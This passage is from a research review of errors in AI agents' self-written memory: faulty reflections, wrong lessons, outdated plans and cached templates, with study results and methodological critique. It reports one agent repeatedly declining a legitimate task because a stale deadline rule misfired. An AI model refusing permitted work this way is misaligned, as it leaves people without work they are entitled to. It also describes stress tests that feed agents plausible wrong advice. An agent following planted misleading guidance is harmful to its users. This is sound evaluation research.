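Mistaking the task altogether seems to be a weakness of older models. When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, all 142 of its reflections named the right object. It still repeated itself nearly as much, with an average RRR of 0.53 compared with 0.64 in the earlier run, and solved only two tasks. It also made new errors. On one task its notes were numbered plans, and the agent then entered lines of planning text as actions. ALFWorld returned "Nothing happens" each time, for nine attempts in a row.

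Finding the cause of a failure remained hard for somewhat later models. For *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 trajectories from six kinds of task. Two language models marked where each trajectory went wrong and why, and a human expert settled disagreements about the main failures. When tested on this material, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were both about 94% accurate at judging whether a trajectory contained a failure. But even when told which steps to look at, GPT-4.1 picked the right type of mistake only 56% of the time and Qwen only 45%. Each model got everything right, from noticing the failure to diagnosing it, on fewer than 30% of trajectories. In a separate test of whether agents avoided a past mistake, only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with success, so a nearly right explanation may be of little use.

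The most recent figures come from *EvoGroup* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 on questions about long group conversations. When the model had low confidence in an answer, it wrote a reflection on what might have gone wrong, before learning whether the answer was correct. GPT-5.5 later analysed the trajectories separately. This analysis agreed with the reflection about where the problem lay in 74.4% of cases and about its cause in 62.0%, but evidence in the trajectory supported the reflection's diagnosis in only 16.8%. The figures cover only low-confidence answers, and the same model produced both the reflections and the analysis, so they are not error rates for reflections in general. They do suggest that a current agent can often find the right part of a trajectory and still give an explanation that the trajectory doesn't support.

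### Extracting the failed steps by program

If agents diagnose badly because they have too little evidence, a program can supply some of what is missing. Dixit and colleagues wrote one that searches an ALFWorld trajectory for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent kept repeating. It adds these and the task to the prompt for the next reflection, with an instruction that the agent not invent its own interpretation.

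With this change, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The first figure is less surprising because the new prompt restates the task and includes an instruction to name the exact objects. The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 when it had no memory. The extra task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent had been following a search route that didn't suit the room, and it looked for another lamp once its notes listed the action that had failed.

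On the four frozen HumanEval problems, the program extracted the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both originally and with the repair, but one problem went from unsolved to solved and another from solved to unsolved. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the structured prompt disrupted an approach that had been working.

The repair did not cause the gain, because the agent solved that problem on its first attempt, before writing any reflection. The paper's text lists the problem as a failure in one place and as a success in another. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44 only because the two problems solved on the first attempt count as zero. On the two problems where the agent wrote reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. With four problems and one run of each, the regression could also be due to chance.

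### Whether flagged rules lead to more flagged rules

Reflexion's notes stay with one task. To see whether errors pass from old rules to new ones, Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of rules in agents' memory stores. They flagged a rule if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and had a success rate at least five percentage points lower on held-out tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. They counted an older rule as a new rule's parent if the older rule had been in the agent's context during the trajectories from which the agent wrote the new one.

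In most of the six settings examined, rules with at least one flagged parent were flagged more often than rules with none. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but task difficulty could too. Suppose an agent often fails at tasks that involve heating objects. The agent will retrieve a sound rule about heating mostly on those tasks, and the rule will get a flag because the tasks are hard. If the agent then writes another sound rule about heating from the same trajectories, that rule will get a flag for the same reason. The flags are also noisy. If an agent succeeds on half of its tasks, a harmless rule that it retrieves only three times has a 50% chance of a flag, because one success in three is too few to avoid one.

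Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the association does not establish a cause. They do not report how many rules were in each group and did not check the totals against the underlying logs. The group without flagged parents also includes rules whose parents were retrieved too few times to judge. Above all, the audit compares the rules' success rates, not their content, so it cannot show that a new rule contains its parent's mistake.

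### Reports from agents in daily use

Very little has been published about wrong self-written guidance in working systems. Three case reports, two from a small calligraphy business and one from an individual developer, give some idea of what happens there. Each is an insider's account of a single system.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes a business that runs about a dozen AI roles, each of which reads its own notes at the start of a session and updates them at the end. In one session, a role confidently gave the same wrong answer three times, repeating an outdated line from its notes. Each time, someone or something had to go back to the original source to correct it. Another role's status file had become a log of its past corrections. That role seemed hesitant and defensive, and the business suspected that reading the log each session was part of the reason, but nobody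 compared the role's behavior with and without the log. The business did measure the files, which held up to 122 kilobytes, but their size shows only how much the agents read. One of the agents wrote the paper, and its own notes were among those studied.

The companion report, *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), used language models to search about 4,000 of the business's conversations. They found roughly 1,900 failures that someone or something had caught, and sorted them by cause. In about 91% of these failures, the agent had the relevant rule in its context but didn't apply it. Ignoring good rules may therefore be a bigger problem for this business than following bad ones. However, the sorting scheme had no category for failures caused by following a wrong rule, so the report could not have measured how common they were.

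The search also missed any failure that nobody caught, and an agent that follows a wrong rule may produce work that looks fine. It missed cases where a rule worked, too. The business first reported that its written self-checks had caught none of 19 cases in which an agent redid settled work. It later added a correction explaining that it had found those cases by searching for human complaints, and people don't complain when a rule prevents a mistake.

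Guidance can also become wrong after an agent writes it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports 118 agent failures logged over six weeks in a personal repository that three AI tools edited every day. Outdated documentation accounted for 48, the largest group. These statements became false as the files around them changed, so checking them when they were written would not have helped. The count of 48 depends heavily on how hard the developer looked, since 35 came from a single day of audits. The agents could add log entries freely but needed approval to change a rule, so the stored guidance was only partly their own work.

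One rule in that repository caused failures. It required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work on the repository's tools when a deadline was close. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old tasks, the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, and deadlines in the old files looked imminent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined one of the five tasks in all six runs, three with the fix under study and three without it. The rule was sensible, and repeating the task did not reveal that the date was wrong.

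## Experiments that swap correct guidance for incorrect guidance

In a swap experiment, researchers keep the model, the tasks and the rest of the context fixed, change only the guidance, and compare success rates. If the agent does worse with one version, the cause is either that version or chance. Researchers can therefore tell a harmful rule from a hard task, which is difficult to do from run logs. The experiment measures how guidance affects the current task, but it usually can't show whether an error would spread to the agent's later notes.

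### Correct and incorrect rules for the same tasks

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write skills in pairs. Both skills in a pair had the same intended scope, but one contained a correct procedural rule and the other an incorrect one. The model Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted the same 30 AppWorld tasks three times. It succeeded on 23% (about 7 tasks) with no skills, 40% (about 12) with the correct skills and 20% (about 6) with the incorrect ones.

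With the incorrect rules, the agent completed about one fewer task than with no guidance, a difference that could easily be chance. It completed six fewer (20 points) than with the correct rules, but most of that gap comes from the help the correct rules gave. The small drop from no guidance doesn't show that incorrect rules do little harm, because the agent already failed 23 of the 30 tasks without guidance, leaving only seven where incorrect rules could lower its score.

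The six-task gap is uncertain because Wang and colleagues have no task-by-task results. If outcomes differed on exactly six tasks, all in favour of the correct rules, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they differed on eight, with seven favouring the correct rules and one the incorrect rules, the chance would be about 7%.

### Wrong lessons that agents wrote themselves

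GPT-5.5 made its rules wrong on purpose, whereas Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, tested mistakes that had arisen naturally. They used retail tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, and picked cases where the agent's normal retrieval returned a lesson that human annotators had confirmed was wrong. They then kept, removed or corrected that lesson and left the other retrieved entries unchanged. Each row below covers 60 runs.

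| Lesson | Runs repeating the error | Runs completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Removing the lesson reduced the number of runs with the same error from 30 to 18 out of 60, so here the wrong guidance seems to have been worse than none. Because the agent still made the error in 18 runs without the lesson, blaming the lesson for all 30 would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.5. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many different lessons or tasks the 60 runs cover. If there were only a few, the evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests.

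In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) switched groups of self-written lessons on and off at random. On AppWorld, the most harmful group for one Qwen model included a rule about the command that ends every task: "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument." Many AppWorld tasks don't call for an answer, but the agent gave one on 69.0% of those tasks with such rules in context and on 37.5% without them.

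In its reviews, the agent had marked this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ends with that command, so the agent credited the rule whenever an attempt went well and never saw the same task done without it. When the agent could see which tests had failed, instead of only a pass or fail verdict, it wrote no such rule.

A rule can also be wrong because it relies on something the agent doesn't know. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent collecting results page by page had a rule to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned." The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without the rule. The system had counted the many separate attempts that produced the rule as support for it. The researchers reworded the rule by hand, telling the agent to set an explicit limit and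 continue until a page came back empty. The agent then passed the task, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%.

### Whether agents use their lessons at all

The largest swap study, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents often make little use of written lessons. The study, by a different group from the one behind ExpeL, compared how much agents depend on past trajectories and on the lessons a model writes from them.

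The experiments tested four systems with 13 models on nine benchmarks. The systems were ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank (which supplies only short lessons) and G-Memory (a shared memory for teams of agents). The benchmarks covered question answering, mathematics, household tasks and web tasks.

Zhao and colleagues altered the trajectories by removing the whole section, emptying it but keeping its heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting trajectories from unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons by removing or emptying the section, corrupting parts of the text, or replacing it with irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols.

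Changing the trajectories usually lowered success much more than changing the lessons. In ALFWorld, G-Memory running on the model Qwen3-235B succeeded on 78.4% of tasks. Replacing its reference trajectories with irrelevant ones cut this to 47.8%, about 41 fewer tasks out of 134. Replacing its lessons with symbols cut it to 77.6%, one task fewer. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of trajectories the agents had collected themselves reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the lessons had small or inconsistent effects. On HotpotQA, ExpeL running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its lessons intact and between 47% and 56% with them altered.

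The pattern also appeared in ReasoningBank, which gives the agent lessons without trajectories it could rely on instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded less often on all four groups of web tasks when the lessons were removed. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with symbols had little effect on success and sometimes raised it slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence or format of the text may help more than its meaning.

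These results don't show that an agent would ignore a plausible wrong rule, because the examples Zhao and colleagues print don't include one. Their "corrupted" lesson is a sensible rule about searching Wikipedia with a few words replaced by error markers, and a reader could still follow most of it. One of their irrelevant lessons, "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", recommends no action, but an irrelevant trajectory is a worked example of doing something else. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much more agents rely on trajectories than on lessons.

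### Three explanations for the difference

Zhao and colleagues first blame the lessons, many of which are vague or don't fit the task. They examined web tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Some lessons distracted the agent from its goal, some led it to rely on outdated assumptions about a page, and others led it to stop checking too early. With Qwen3-32B, distraction accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website.

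In one of the paper's examples, the failure attributed to a lesson may be a grading error. The agent had to find the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. With lessons, it reported an order dated October 2022, and the evaluation marked it as failed. Without lessons, it reported a different order and passed, but another example in the same paper dates that order to May 2023.

Their second explanation is that models give lessons little weight. They used the gradients of the model's internal calculations to estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. In Qwen3 models, lessons scored low, past trajectories scored moderately, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. However, they measured this just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the first step, its influence would by then be part of the current attempt and would be counted there.

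The third explanation is that some tasks don't need stored experience, because the model already knows enough. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of exact answers on 100 questions from each set.

| Change | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
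| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Trajectories emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Trajectories shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Trajectories irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No change moved any score by more than seven questions, and the smaller model often did better on MuSiQue with damaged experience. With 100 questions per cell, differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. On these questions, even the trajectories made little difference.

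The content of notes matters more when the agent can't get the information elsewhere. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents trained to save notes during long tasks. When the system cleared the agent's context, the researchers either blanked the notes or swapped in notes from another task. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank notes and 11.5 with swapped ones. But these notes recorded the agent's progress on the current task, whereas an agent can often manage without lessons from earlier tasks.

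### Plausible errors do more harm than noise

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested five models on 77 tasks from WebArena, which provides working copies of websites. They wrote plausible but wrong advice for each task. When this advice was visible at every step, the success rate fell by 20.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 14.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Notes written for other tasks on the same website changed the success rate by no more than 3 points, much like the irrelevant lessons in the faithfulness study.

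The models followed the wrong advice on their first step in 63% to 72% of tasks, as judged by a language model. The harm was greater for agents that performed better to begin with. On the tasks where it followed the advice, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while a small Gemma model's fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%. The Gemma model was already failing most of its tasks, as was the agent in the AppWorld test. Results on the 77 tasks probably overstate the typical harm, because the researchers chose tasks on which advice had already changed the outcome for one of two Qwen models.

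*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) compared noise with plausible errors in an agent that rewrites its text memory overnight. The researchers corrupted some of the passages containing an answer but left at least one intact. When they used random text, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly, about the same as the 75% it scored with no corruption. When they used plausible wrong details, it answered only 40% correctly. A model can recognise random text and work around it, but a plausible error, such as a wrong date format, looks just like correct information. In one run with random text, the agent's memory contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted, compared with one note in a run with wrong details.

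### Wrong guidance on reasoning questions

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) planted wrong rules in the instructions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. A rule to round results to the nearest ten cut arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%. A rule to write counts in words cut counting accuracy from 90% to 0%, because the model wrote "five" where the grader required "5". The model did not follow a third rule, about how to answer navigation questions.

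In a second study, He tested ten wrong rules on Qwen3-4B and another small model, looking for any that lowered accuracy in their category by at least 30 points. Only the rounding rule did. The models didn't follow rules that contradicted basic facts, such as treating a week as six days. This fits the experiment with capital cities, in which agents repeated false records less often about places they knew well. An agent's existing knowledge partly protects it from false facts but does little to protect it from a wrong convention, such as a date format or a way of rounding.

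In a small test that went beyond most swap experiments, He also found that a model can keep a wrong rule after seeing the failure it caused. He showed the model one failure and the correct answer, then asked it to revise its instructions. After a rounding failure, the model usually limited the rounding rule, which fixed the problem in five of six cases. After a failure caused by writing counts in words, it fixed the problem in none of 12 cases. In six of those, the model attributed the failure to not following the rule, when following the rule had made the answer wrong. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly. The prompt had asked the model to keep its answer-format rules, but even when He relaxed that request, only 1 of 11 revisions fixed the problem.

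More capable models also lose accuracy on hard questions when someone gives them bad advice. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading hint to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions. GPT-5.5 fell from 45.4% to 38.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 45.5% to 41.6%. On τ²-bench, misleading suggestions from the simulated customer lowered the same models' scores by 20.3 and 10.0 points, respectively. The advice came from the user, whom models learn to obey, so an agent might treat its own notes differently. A stored rule would also rarely be designed to mislead on a particular question, as these hints were.

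### Corrections can be ignored too

A wrong rule does no harm if the agent ignores it, but the agent may also ignore a correction written as a rule. If someone finds the invoice agent's mistaken date rule and adds a note that one supplier puts the month first, the agent may ignore the note and keep following the old rule. Deleting or rewriting the old rule is safer, because this removes the mistake even if the agent never acts on the new text.

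Agents act on some corrections. In the retail experiment, they repeated the error less often with a corrected lesson than with no lesson, though the difference was only six runs. Storing a successful attempt alongside the corrected rule might also help, since agents in the faithfulness experiments depended more on trajectories than on rules, but Zhao and colleagues tested neither kind of correction.

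A rule's specificity probably matters too. Several of the wrong rules that agents followed named an exact action, such as passing a non-empty answer or rounding to the nearest ten. General advice about refining a search is easier to ignore, whether it is right or wrong. More specific lessons should therefore be more useful when they are right, but more dangerous when they are wrong.

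## Reused plans that no longer fit the task

Unlike the wrong rules in the swap experiments, a parameterised plan can do harm even if it was correct when the agent stored it, because the next task may differ in ways the plan's steps and blanks don't allow for.

### From one success to a reusable plan

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld, the text-only household, has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. It opens cabinet 3 to look for the mug, finds nothing, and goes on to countertop 2, where the mug is. It heats the mug in the microwave, returns to cabinet 3 and puts the mug inside. A model can turn this trajectory into a plan and reuse it as follows:

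1. Choose the steps. The model drops the failed search and keeps six actions: go to countertop 2, take the mug, go to the microwave, heat the mug, go to cabinet 3, put the mug inside.
2. Replace particulars with blanks. The mug becomes {object}, countertop 2 becomes {source} and cabinet 3 becomes {destination}.
3. State when the plan applies, here to any task that asks for a heated object in a given place.
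4. Store the plan under that description.
5. Match a new task. When a later task asks for a heated potato on the dining table, the system retrieves the plan because its description fits.
6. Fill the blanks with the potato, the place where the agent found it, and the dining table.
7. Execute the steps.

The agent might fill a blank in the plan with the wrong value. If a new task asks for a heated mug and the agent finds a cup first, it may enter the cup as {object}. Every command then works, but the task fails because the agent heated the wrong object.

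The model might also leave a detail from the old task in the plan as a fixed value. If "countertop 2" stays in the plan, the agent will look there for the mug in every room, even when the mug is somewhere else.

A plan can also omit a precondition, as the one above does. Cabinet 3 was open at the end only because the agent had opened it during its search, and the model cut that step from the plan. If the plan is reused on a closed cabinet, its last action fails.

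Finally, the environment can change. If a new version of the game requires "move mug 1 to cabinet 3" instead of "put mug 1 in cabinet 3", it will reject the command in the old plan, even though the plan was correct when it was written.

### Old details left in the plan

Agent Workflow Memory's plan for a map site kept the numbers of two text boxes. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in text plans that this system wrote for a shopping site. Three of the plans type a product name into the search box, but each gives a different number for the box (621, 565 and 473). One of these three plans is a general product search, but its title limits it to gaming accessories and its first step opens the Video Games category.

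Stored guidance can keep details from an earlier task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty*, Zhang and colleagues quote an item that ACE, the playbook system, stored for all tasks that involve heating an object and putting it somewhere. It tells the agent to finish by putting the mug in the cabinet, although such tasks can also end at a countertop or a shelf. They class the item as too narrow to transfer. It is more a waste of space than a danger, because an agent heating a potato can see that the advice is about a mug.

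An outdated number is harder for an agent to recognise. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra control a simulated robot by naming positions for its arms. The model rewrote its notes after each training attempt, and the final notes stayed fixed for 510 test scenes. The robot succeeded in 81.7% of these scenes with the notes and 46.7% without them.

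The notes combine general lessons with coordinates from earlier attempts. The instructions for writing the notes describe coordinates as evidence about one scene, not as commands to repeat in another. GPT-6-Astra often repeated the coordinates anyway. In 41 of the 93 failures, at least a quarter of the arm movements ended within a centimetre of a stored position.

Successful attempts also repeated stored coordinates, so the repetition doesn't show that the coordinates caused 41 failures. On a nut-tightening task, all 6 failures and all 14 successes made more than half of their movements near stored positions. Without the notes, the robot had succeeded on 2 of those 20 scenes. Across all 510 scenes, the median share of movements near a stored position was 25%, so about half of all attempts would count as repetition by the same definition, compared with 44% of the failures.

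Whether the object layout changed matters more. Seven of the 26 tasks kept the same layout in training and testing, and these account for 27 of the 41 failures with repeated coordinates. But repeating coordinates is also sensible when nothing has moved. In the median successful run on these tasks, 76% of movements ended near a stored position, compared with 11% on unseen layouts. GPT-6-Astra therefore seems to have relied on stored coordinates mostly where they were still valid.

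The stored coordinates could still have been wrong by a small margin. In the notes on nut tightening, positions from successful and stalled attempts are only a few millimetres apart, and in one failed test the robot kept placing the nut near a stored position without ever threading it. To find out how many failures the coordinates caused, someone would have to delete them from the notes, keep the lessons and rerun the same scenes.

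A lesson can be bad even if it contains no coordinates. In four of seven successful training attempts at putting pens in a holder, the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place when success was registered. The notes recommend this adjustment, with the caveat that it may not have caused the success. With the notes, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 test scenes, and it hardly used stored positions in the 15 failures. It had succeeded in 3 of 20 without the notes, so the lesson may have been useless but not harmful.

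### When the commands have changed

An outdated command can do much more damage than a leftover detail. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten past successful trajectories for each of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks. The trajectories were complete, without blanks, and came from an earlier project that used an older set of commands. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two Qwen2.5 models completed and the average length of the retrieved material.

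| Retrieved material | Tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Past successes, unchanged | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Past successes, shortened | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Past successes, commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| MATE (commands updated, text condensed) | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |

The smaller model completed 97 tasks without help and only 27 after reading about successful attempts. After Li and colleagues updated the commands in 19 of 877 lines, about 2%, it completed 110. A few lines can matter this much because an agent that copies one rejected command at a necessary step can't finish the task.

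Shortening the trajectories without updating them recovered only 3 points for the smaller model, so length was not its main problem. The same change recovered 11 of the 18 points the larger model had lost, though some of that gain could be because the shorter text also contained fewer outdated commands.

The unchanged trajectories also lowered the success rate of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, from 78.4% to 59.7%. It failed 38 tasks that it had completed without them and completed 13 that it had failed. Past successes can still help if they were collected with the current commands. Trajectories of this kind raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate from 72.4% to 79.9%.

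Plans with blanks seem to have been less affected. In the same tests, Agent Workflow Memory scored 68.7% with the smaller model and 90.3% with the larger one. ExpeL, which shows the agent past successes alongside its rules, scored 15.7% and 66.4%. A plan that describes a routine may give the agent fewer literal commands to copy, though Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Their repair, MATE, is an ordinary program that runs after retrieval and before the agent reads anything. It removes old instructions, pairs each action with what the agent saw before and after it, and replaces outdated commands using a fixed list. In a further test, the sequence of actions alone, at 290 tokens, did about as well as MATE's fuller records. The fixed list limits the method, because someone has to know which commands have changed, and MATE leaves unlisted commands unchanged.

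Condensing trajectories can also remove useful information. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which each trip must meet several constraints, the larger model produced a fully acceptable plan for 11.3% of requests when it used whole trajectories and 6.4% when it used MATE.

### Deleting one plan from a web shopper's memory

Zhang and colleagues ran a deletion test, which the robot study lacks. They had a model write eight plans from 128 successful WebShop trajectories, then removed one plan and left the other seven unchanged.

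The removed plan was for cases where the first page of search results contains no match. Its steps are to click "Next", click {candidate_item_id}, select the required options and buy. It doesn't specify how many pages to try or what counts as a suitable product. Other stored plans include an instruction to open the best match, but this one provides no way to choose a value for {candidate_item_id}.

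| | GPT-5.4-mini, all plans | GPT-5.4-mini, plan removed | GPT-5-mini, all plans | GPT-5-mini, plan removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 50 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Tasks with a purchase | 14 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Page turns | 421 | 181 | 559 | 246 |

For both models, the number of solved tasks and the number of tasks in which the agent bought anything rose by the same amount. The plan seems to have hurt the agent by keeping it turning pages, not by leading it to buy the wrong product.

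Each condition ran only once. If the two sets of 50 tasks had been independent samples, a gap as large as 7 tasks solved against 14 would arise by chance about 14% of the time, and the gap for GPT-5-mini is even weaker evidence. The change in behaviour is much clearer, since page turns fell by more than half with both models. Even without the plan, GPT-5.4-mini failed 36 of the 50 tasks, so most of its failures had other causes.

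The plan may lack a stopping rule because it was written from 128 trajectories that all ended in a fully correct purchase. The model that wrote it had no example of an agent turning page after page and never finding what it needed. The plan remained unchanged after two more rounds of consolidation had doubled the store to 16 plans.

### Saving money with cached plans

Some systems reuse plans mainly because planning is expensive. A *cache* keeps the result of earlier work so that a computer doesn't have to repeat it. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a cache of plans for agents in which a large model plans and a small model reads the documents.

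In their example, the large model works out how to answer a question about Costco's working capital ratio in 2019. After it succeeds, a filter and a small model remove the company, the year and the figures from the plan. This leaves a template with two steps: find total current assets and total current liabilities, then divide the assets by the liabilities. The system stores the template under the keyword "working capital ratio". When a question about Best Buy in 2021 produces the same keyword, a small model fills in the new company and year and reaches the answer, 1.19, without the large model.

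Caching cut costs by 50.31% on average and cut running time by 27.28% on a sample of 100 financial questions. On the full set of 200 questions, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, or 11 more wrong answers.

Badly fitting plans may not have caused most of that loss, because whenever the cache finds a match, a small model also takes over from GPT-4o as the planner. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the small Llama planner with a small Qwen model, accuracy was 90.0%. The templates also helped the Llama model considerably. On its own, it answered 54% of the questions correctly, and the cache found a match for 46% of questions, so overall accuracy should have been about 74% if the templates had not helped.

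The main system reuses a plan only if the keywords are identical. The researchers also tried accepting similar keywords, which showed when reusing plans stops helping.

| Similarity required | Questions with a match | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Loosening the match requirement from identical keywords to 60% similarity added about 36 matches and 17 wrong answers. Without a template, the Llama planner would have answered about 13 of 36 average questions wrong. The extra templates therefore seem not to have helped, and may have been slightly misleading.

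Similar wording is a poor sign that two tasks need the same plan. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of "check email" and "send email", which have a similarity score of 0.91, where identical texts score 1. Two phrasings of the same request can score only 0.65. A threshold low enough to match those phrasings would also match "check email" with "send email".

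Basu tested this on 1,193 English requests of 20 kinds. With a threshold of 0.70, a similarity-based cache found a match for 16.9% of requests, and 83.1% of those matches were of the right kind. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cut the matches to 5.6% of requests but raised the share that were right only to 84.8%. The wrong matches at that threshold were about one in seven of all matches but less than 1% of all requests, so a low overall error rate can hide how unreliable the matches are.

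Basu's alternative classifies a request by its action and target, such as retrieving email, and leaves the sender as a blank to fill in. It was right 91.1% of the time on a set with eight kinds of request. On the set with 20 kinds, it matched nearly every request, but only 55.3% of its classifications were right. Even a correct classification may be too broad, because recipe searches, directions and film recommendations all count as web searches in this scheme. Basu didn't execute any plans in these tests, so the figures don't show how often a wrong match made a task fail.

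A system can make a new plan when a reused one doesn't work. *MeCo* (2026), a planner for teams of robots, returns a task to a language model if it can't build a valid plan from a similar stored task. According to the paper, a poor stored task can also add redundant steps, which a validity check alone would not catch.

### What a program can check

A plan stored as text is hard to test because the model's own decisions also affect the result. For example, an agent testing a text plan for heating a mug may find the cabinet closed, open it, and finish the task, which hides the missing step. A program performs only the steps it contains, so the same test would fail at the closed door. A program can also include the precondition as an instruction to open {destination} if it is closed. A text plan can state the same condition, but the agent might not apply it.

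Wang and colleagues' agent writes its web routines as Python functions and tests each new function by repeating the original task with it. The system first removes any recorded steps after the last function call, so that the agent can't pass by repeating the old answer. The system stores the function only if a language model judges the task complete, the agent called the function, and every call changed the web page. *WebXSkill* (2026), a more recent system, also stores web skills as readable programs.

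New functions passed their trial on 15.6% of occasions, whereas Agent Workflow Memory, which has no such trial, added text plans on 31.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of WebArena's 812 tasks with no stored skills, 36.3% with text plans and 40.4% with tested functions. The paper's headline gains for tested functions, 23.5% over no stored skills and 11.3% over text plans, are relative. In percentage points, they are 7.7 and 4.1.

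Most of the improvement may come from testing. On the shopping site, the agent scored 40.1% when it could call the tested functions and 39.0% when it could only read text versions of them. Untested text plans scored 32.6% or 34.8%, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. But the tested text also began as code, which may have made it clearer and more general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

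A trial on the original task would catch only one of the four failures in the household example, and the other three appear later, if at all.

| Failure | Trial on the original task | Use on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters a cup instead of a mug | Not caught | No error, because every command works |
| "Countertop 2" remains in the plan | Not caught, because the mug is still there | Error if the mug is elsewhere |
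| No step opens the cabinet | Caught, because the door is closed again | Error if the door is closed |
| "Put" has become "move" | Not caught, because the change comes later | Error |

Testing the function on a second task in a different room would also catch the leftover countertop. The cup is harder to catch because only a check of the final result can reveal it. In Wang and colleagues' system, a language model does that check, and it could also accept a cup.

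Wang and colleagues moved their agent from a simulated shop to the website of Target, an American retailer, where its stored sorting function no longer worked. The function selected an option from a drop-down menu, but Target's site opens a sidebar instead. The agent often recognised the mismatch and rarely tried the function. It scored 90% on ten shopping tasks there, compared with 80% for an agent with no stored skills, so the outdated function did no visible harm.

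Another option is to check a plan while the agent carries it out. *AgenticCache* (2026) describes an agent that acts on cached next steps while a language model generates a next step for the same situation in the background. In one example, the agent follows a cached step to transport an object it has just picked up. While the agent is on its way, the model returns a different step, which is to fetch another object first. The system then replaces the current step and lowers the cached step's score. This can correct a plan before it causes an error, but the agent may already have acted on the wrong step when the model's reply arrives.

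## Long experiments in which the memory keeps growing

A swap experiment shows how one entry affects the tasks on which the agent reads it. To find out whether errors build up, researchers have to let an agent work through hundreds or thousands of tasks and add to its memory as it goes. Some agents in these experiments store their past outputs unchanged. Others have a model rewrite what they learned into general notes, and the two kinds of memory fail in different ways.

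### Storing every output, or only the good ones

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that store records of past tasks rather than rules. Each record contains a task and the output the agent gave. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar tasks and uses them as worked examples.

One agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions from clinicians about hospital data, retrieving four records from its memory for each question. Another planned a car's path in 2,000 traffic scenes, using one record as an example each time. A third identified attacks in the network traffic of connected devices. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini and began with 100 to 180 records in memory.

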